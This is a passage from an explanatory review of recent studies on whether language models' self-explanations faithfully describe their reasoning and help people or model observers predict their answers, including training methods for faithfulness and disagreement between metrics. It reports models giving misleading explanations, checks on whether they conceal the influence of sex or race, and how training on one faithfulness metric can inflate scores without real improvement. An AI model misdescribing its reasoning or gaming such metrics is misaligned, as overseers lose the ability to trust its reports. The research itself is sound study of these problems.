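Mayne and colleagues looked for signs that models were concealing the influence of sex or race on the income task. Highly misleading explanations were no more common when the two records differed in sex or race, but they were more common when the records differed in education (by a factor of 1.4 or 1.6; the paper gives both figures) or occupation. The researchers conclude that the models mostly have trouble describing how they use the relevant facts. This conclusion may not extend to moral questions, because the pedestrian dilemma looks more like a case of an unmentioned preference about gender.

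Models also answer inconsistently from one run to the next, which limits how accurately any observer can predict them. For Qwen3-32B, an observer who always knew the model's most likely answer would reach an NSG of 77.8%. The actual NSG was 35.6%, so inconsistency explains only part of the shortfall.

### People became confident, but hardly more accurate

The observers in that study were all language models, but *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) used both models and people. The questions came from StrategyQA, a yes-or-no dataset that requires some background knowledge, with questions such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-3.3-70B answered the questions and explained their answers, either by reasoning step by step beforehand or by justifying the answer afterwards.

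The researchers created the related questions in seven ways. Language models generated three sets, and the other four came from controlled edits, such as replacing a word with a near-synonym, adding background facts, or turning "Do all birds fly?" into "Do some birds fly?"

Explanations raised accuracy by about 30 points for the weaker of two model judges and by about 15 points for the stronger. The accuracy of 28 volunteers, who saw only GPT-4's explanations, rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more correct predictions out of 700. Their accuracy rose by one point on one of the three sets of questions written by language models and did not rise on the other two.

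The volunteers' confidence, however, rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some of the rise may come from considering the same question a second time, but the volunteers clearly thought they had learned much more from the explanations than they had. One volunteer at first correctly predicted the model's answer to a question about how dangerous a job is. After reading an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, the volunteer wrongly concluded that the model would call police work dangerous. Explanations helped most when they stated a rule that also answered the new question.

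The large gap between people and model judges is probably partly due to the scoring. The model judges could decline to guess if they found no way to infer the answer, while the volunteers had to guess every time. Without explanations, the weaker judge was right on only 40.5% of the questions with added background facts, below the 50% expected from random guessing, so it probably declined often. An explanation could raise such a judge's score simply by making it guess more often.

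On the questions that people answered, the model judge's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, with or without explanations, which is not much better than chance for yes-or-no predictions. Results from model observers, including those of Mayne and colleagues, are therefore weak evidence about what human readers would learn.

### Written reasons against highlighted evidence

In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) compared models' own explanations with feature attributions, a simpler kind of explanation that identifies which parts of the input most affected the answer. They changed pieces of the input, recorded how the output changed, and put the result into words, such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences", followed by the most influential sentence.

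They tested three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on SQuAD 2.0, where the model answers questions about a Wikipedia passage or says that the passage doesn't contain the answer. The related question was another question about the same passage, and there were 1,204 pairs. The observer was GPT-5 mini, which had to predict the model's exact answer. The table shows how much each explanation raised its accuracy, with the range across the three models:

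| Explanation | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| Most influential sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Most influential sentence and word | 8.1 to 8.9 |
| Explanation written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Influential evidence, rewritten in fluent prose | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Most influential word | −1.1 to 0.6 |

The plainly quoted sentence was much more useful to the observer than the model's own after-the-fact explanation. Rewriting the evidence more fluently removed most of its value, perhaps because the rewriter had to fit it into one short sentence and dropped details the observer needed.

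The success of step-by-step reasoning needs careful interpretation, because both questions concern the same passage and reasoning about the first may already contain what the observer needs for the second. In one printed example, the model states in its reasoning that the passage doesn't mention an Office of Eastern Medicine, and the second question is when that office was founded. The statement tells the observer something useful about the passage but reveals little about how the model makes decisions.

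Swapping the reasoning between models supports this interpretation. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of Llama's own answers by 24.0 points and of the other two models' answers by 18.2 on average, so about three-quarters of the benefit carried over. This share is smaller than in Mayne and colleagues' experiment, but in both cases most of the benefit came from the explanation's information about the problem, and a smaller part was specific to the model that wrote it.

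The 2026 studies disagree about which kind of explanation is best, so they don't support a general rule that reasoning before the answer makes a model easier to predict. In the StrategyQA study, explanations written after the answer were as good as step-by-step reasoning for both judges. On SQuAD they were far worse, but the prompt had asked for concise explanations, which may have been too short to contain much. Mayne and colleagues found that Qwen 3's explanations to the user were more informative than its internal reasoning. The reasoning averaged 722 words, against 135 for the explanations, which may have made the relevant points harder to find.

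### Building the evidence into the explanation

If explanations already contain a little information about the model that wrote them, training might add more. MaRio, an earlier method, rewarded a model for plausible and useful explanations but not for faithful ones. Several groups have since trained models for faithfulness directly.

*Graph-Guided Textual Explanation Generation Framework* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) introduced G-TEX, which aims to make a model's explanation draw on the same evidence as its answer. An attribution method first highlights the parts of the input that mattered for the answer. A graph layer, a part of a network that passes information between linked items, then feeds these highlights into the model as it writes the explanation. Yuan and colleagues report that explanations on three reasoning datasets were more faithful with this guidance than without it.

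A graph suits this purpose because words often matter in combination. Sun, whose thesis includes G-TEX, gives a fact-checking example in which the name "Rodney" appears in both the claim and the evidence. A link between the two mentions can show that their match supports the claim, whereas highlighting each word separately would only mark "Rodney" as important.

G-TEX can only be as faithful as its highlights, and even with perfect highlights its explanations can be false. The model that relies on "sleeping" could mention that word in its explanation and still misdescribe the reason for its answer.

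### Training on one-word explanations

Nobody has a collection of explanations known to be faithful, so Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, built an approximate one. For each input x with predicted label ŷ, they hid one word w at a time and measured its influence:

I(w) = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | x without w)

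In "I hate waking up early", hiding "hate" would lower the probability of the label "negative" more than hiding any other word. The team used the most influential word to construct explanations in three styles. The model could name the word, repeat the sentence with the word blacked out, or replace the word so that the label changes, as in "I love waking up early". They call these explanations pseudo-faithful because they are more likely than the model's own to pass a test of faithfulness, but not certain to.

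The test edits the input as the explanation suggests and counts the explanation as faithful if the model's label changes. Even the constructed explanations passed only 30% to 44% of the time on a set of tweets, because changing one word often doesn't flip a label. The models' original explanations passed 9% to 34% of the time.

Doi and colleagues trained two versions of Tulu 2, a model based on Llama 2, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They used 50,000 constructed explanations at a time, mixed with ordinary instructions so that the models wouldn't forget their other skills. The three tasks were the sentiment of tweets, natural language inference and news topics. The pass rate rose in 15 of the 18 combinations of model, task and style, and fell in the other three. On tweets, the larger model's pass rate rose from 14.0% to 25.5% when naming a word and from 30.3% to 59.5% when replacing one.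 Training on the correct labels instead mostly brought no improvement.

The improvement carried over most widely when the model was trained to name words. Such a model also did better when it could name several words, and on tasks it hadn't been trained on, though only modestly. After training on tweets, the larger model's pass rate rose by 7.2 points on inference and 4.4 on news topics. It also got better at blacking out and replacing words in tweets, though it hadn't been trained to do either. Models trained in the other two styles had trouble on new tasks.

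Doi and colleagues report no significant drop in accuracy, but in their results on news topics, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 75.0% to 53.2% and the larger one's from 81.5% to 59.7% after the models learned to name influential words. This drop may also partly explain the higher pass rate, since a model that is less sure of its answers may change them more easily when a word is removed. It can't be the whole explanation, because on tweets both accuracy and the pass rate went up. Counting how often the label changes when a random word is removed, before and after training, would show how much of the improvement is real.

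A one-word explanation also leaves out how the word influenced the answer.

### Training models to describe their internals

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models to describe what their internal features represent, how changes to their internal activity would affect the output, and which parts of an input influenced an answer. They produced the correct descriptions with existing interpretability tools, which analyse a network's internal activity. After training on tens of thousands of examples, the models could answer new questions of these kinds. A model generally learned to describe itself better than a different model could learn to describe it, even when the other model was more capable.

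This is stronger evidence of privileged self-knowledge than the swapped explanations, because both models described the same network. But interpretability tools supply the answers used for training, so the model may also learn the tools' errors. And a model that can report what one internal feature represents may not explain its answers any better in ordinary sentences. Mayne and colleagues suggest that such training might carry over to everyday explanations, which would be worth testing with NSG.

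*Making LLMs Say What They Think* applies a similar approach to chain-of-thought reasoning. It measures how well the written reasoning agrees with the strategy that interpretability tools detect inside the model, on tasks that include two-step questions.

### Does training on one metric improve the others?

Faithfulness metrics often disagree about the same explanation. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) found that, for some models, at least half of the reasoning that the hint test marked as unfaithful passed another metric. A developer who trains a model to score well on one metric therefore needs to know whether its scores on the others improve too.

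Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, tested this with six metrics. Four of them alter the written reasoning and record what happens to the answer:

- **Early answering** cuts the reasoning short.
- **Filler tokens** replace it with meaningless symbols such as dots.
- **Adding a mistake** inserts an error into one step and lets the model continue.
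- **Paraphrasing** rewords the first part and lets the model continue.

If the model depends on its reasoning, the probability of the original answer should fall after the first three changes and stay the same after paraphrasing. The fifth metric, CC-SHAP, was too slow for training, so the team used it only for evaluation.

The sixth alters the model instead of the text. The researchers train the model to forget the content of one reasoning step and check whether its answer changes. The score is the share of steps for which the answer changes, so two steps out of five gives 0.4.

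For training, a model wrote several chains of reasoning for each question, and one metric picked the most and least faithful. The model then learned either to imitate the best one, or to prefer the best to the worst, a method called direct preference optimisation. The team did this with three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on school science questions and logic puzzles, and counted how often a metric that had played no part in the training improved:

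| Metric used for training | Metric tested | Cases that improved |
|---|---|---|
| One of the four that alter the reasoning | Another of the four | 96 of 144 (67%) |
| One of the four that alter the reasoning | Forgetting a step | 40 of 48 (83%) |
| Forgetting a step | The four, and CC-SHAP | 47 of 55 (85%) |

If training affected the other metrics only at random, about half of the cases would improve. So there is some transfer, but it is weak among the four metrics that look most alike. The changes were also small. Averaged over all metrics, scores rose by 0.013 with imitation and 0.020 with preference training, on scales with a range of 1 or 2.

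Sun and colleagues recommend training on the forgetting metric because its benefits spread more consistently. The margin over the reverse direction is only 2 percentage points, and it depends on which cases they counted. The 55 cases leave out Llama trained by imitation on the logic puzzles, where imitation did much worse than preference training, but the 48 cases include it. If the five missing cases had all failed, the figure would fall from 47 of 55 (85%) to 47 of 60 (78%).

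The forgetting metric may also be flawed, because forgetting can apparently disturb a model enough to change its answer whether or not the reasoning step mattered. In *Disentangling the Effects of Unlearning in Measuring Parametric Faithfulness of Chain-of-Thought*, Mitsuhashi, Morio and colleagues made models forget irrelevant facts, or reasoning steps with their words shuffled, and still got substantial scores.

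Two of the metrics seem to conflict. When the team trained models to react to added mistakes, the models' paraphrasing scores got worse in 8 of 12 cases. A model that has learned to change its answer when its reasoning changes may also do so when only the wording changes.

This became clearer when the researchers merged a version of Llama trained on early answering with one trained on filler tokens. On the science questions, the early-answering score rose from 0.12 to 0.38 and the filler score from 0.15 to 0.38. The paraphrasing score, which should be zero, moved further away, from −0.022 to −0.040. The merged model would look much more faithful on three of the metrics and slightly more erratic on the fourth, paraphrasing.

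A higher score on the metric used for training is therefore poor evidence that explanations have become more faithful. Improvement on a metric not used in training is better evidence, especially if that metric rewards something different, as paraphrasing does here. Counterfactual simulatability would be a useful outside check because it measures whether the explanation helps someone predict the model's behaviour. Doi and colleagues leave it for future work, and Sun and colleagues did not include it among the six metrics they used.

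Mayne and colleagues suggest using NSG as a training signal. A model could then raise its score by describing its decisions better, or by changing its later answers to match what it had said. Researchers would learn little about self-knowledge from the second kind of improvement, but users might still benefit from it. If GPT-5.2 claims to follow a principle of not taking active measures, for example, going straight on in both versions of the dilemma would be an improvement.
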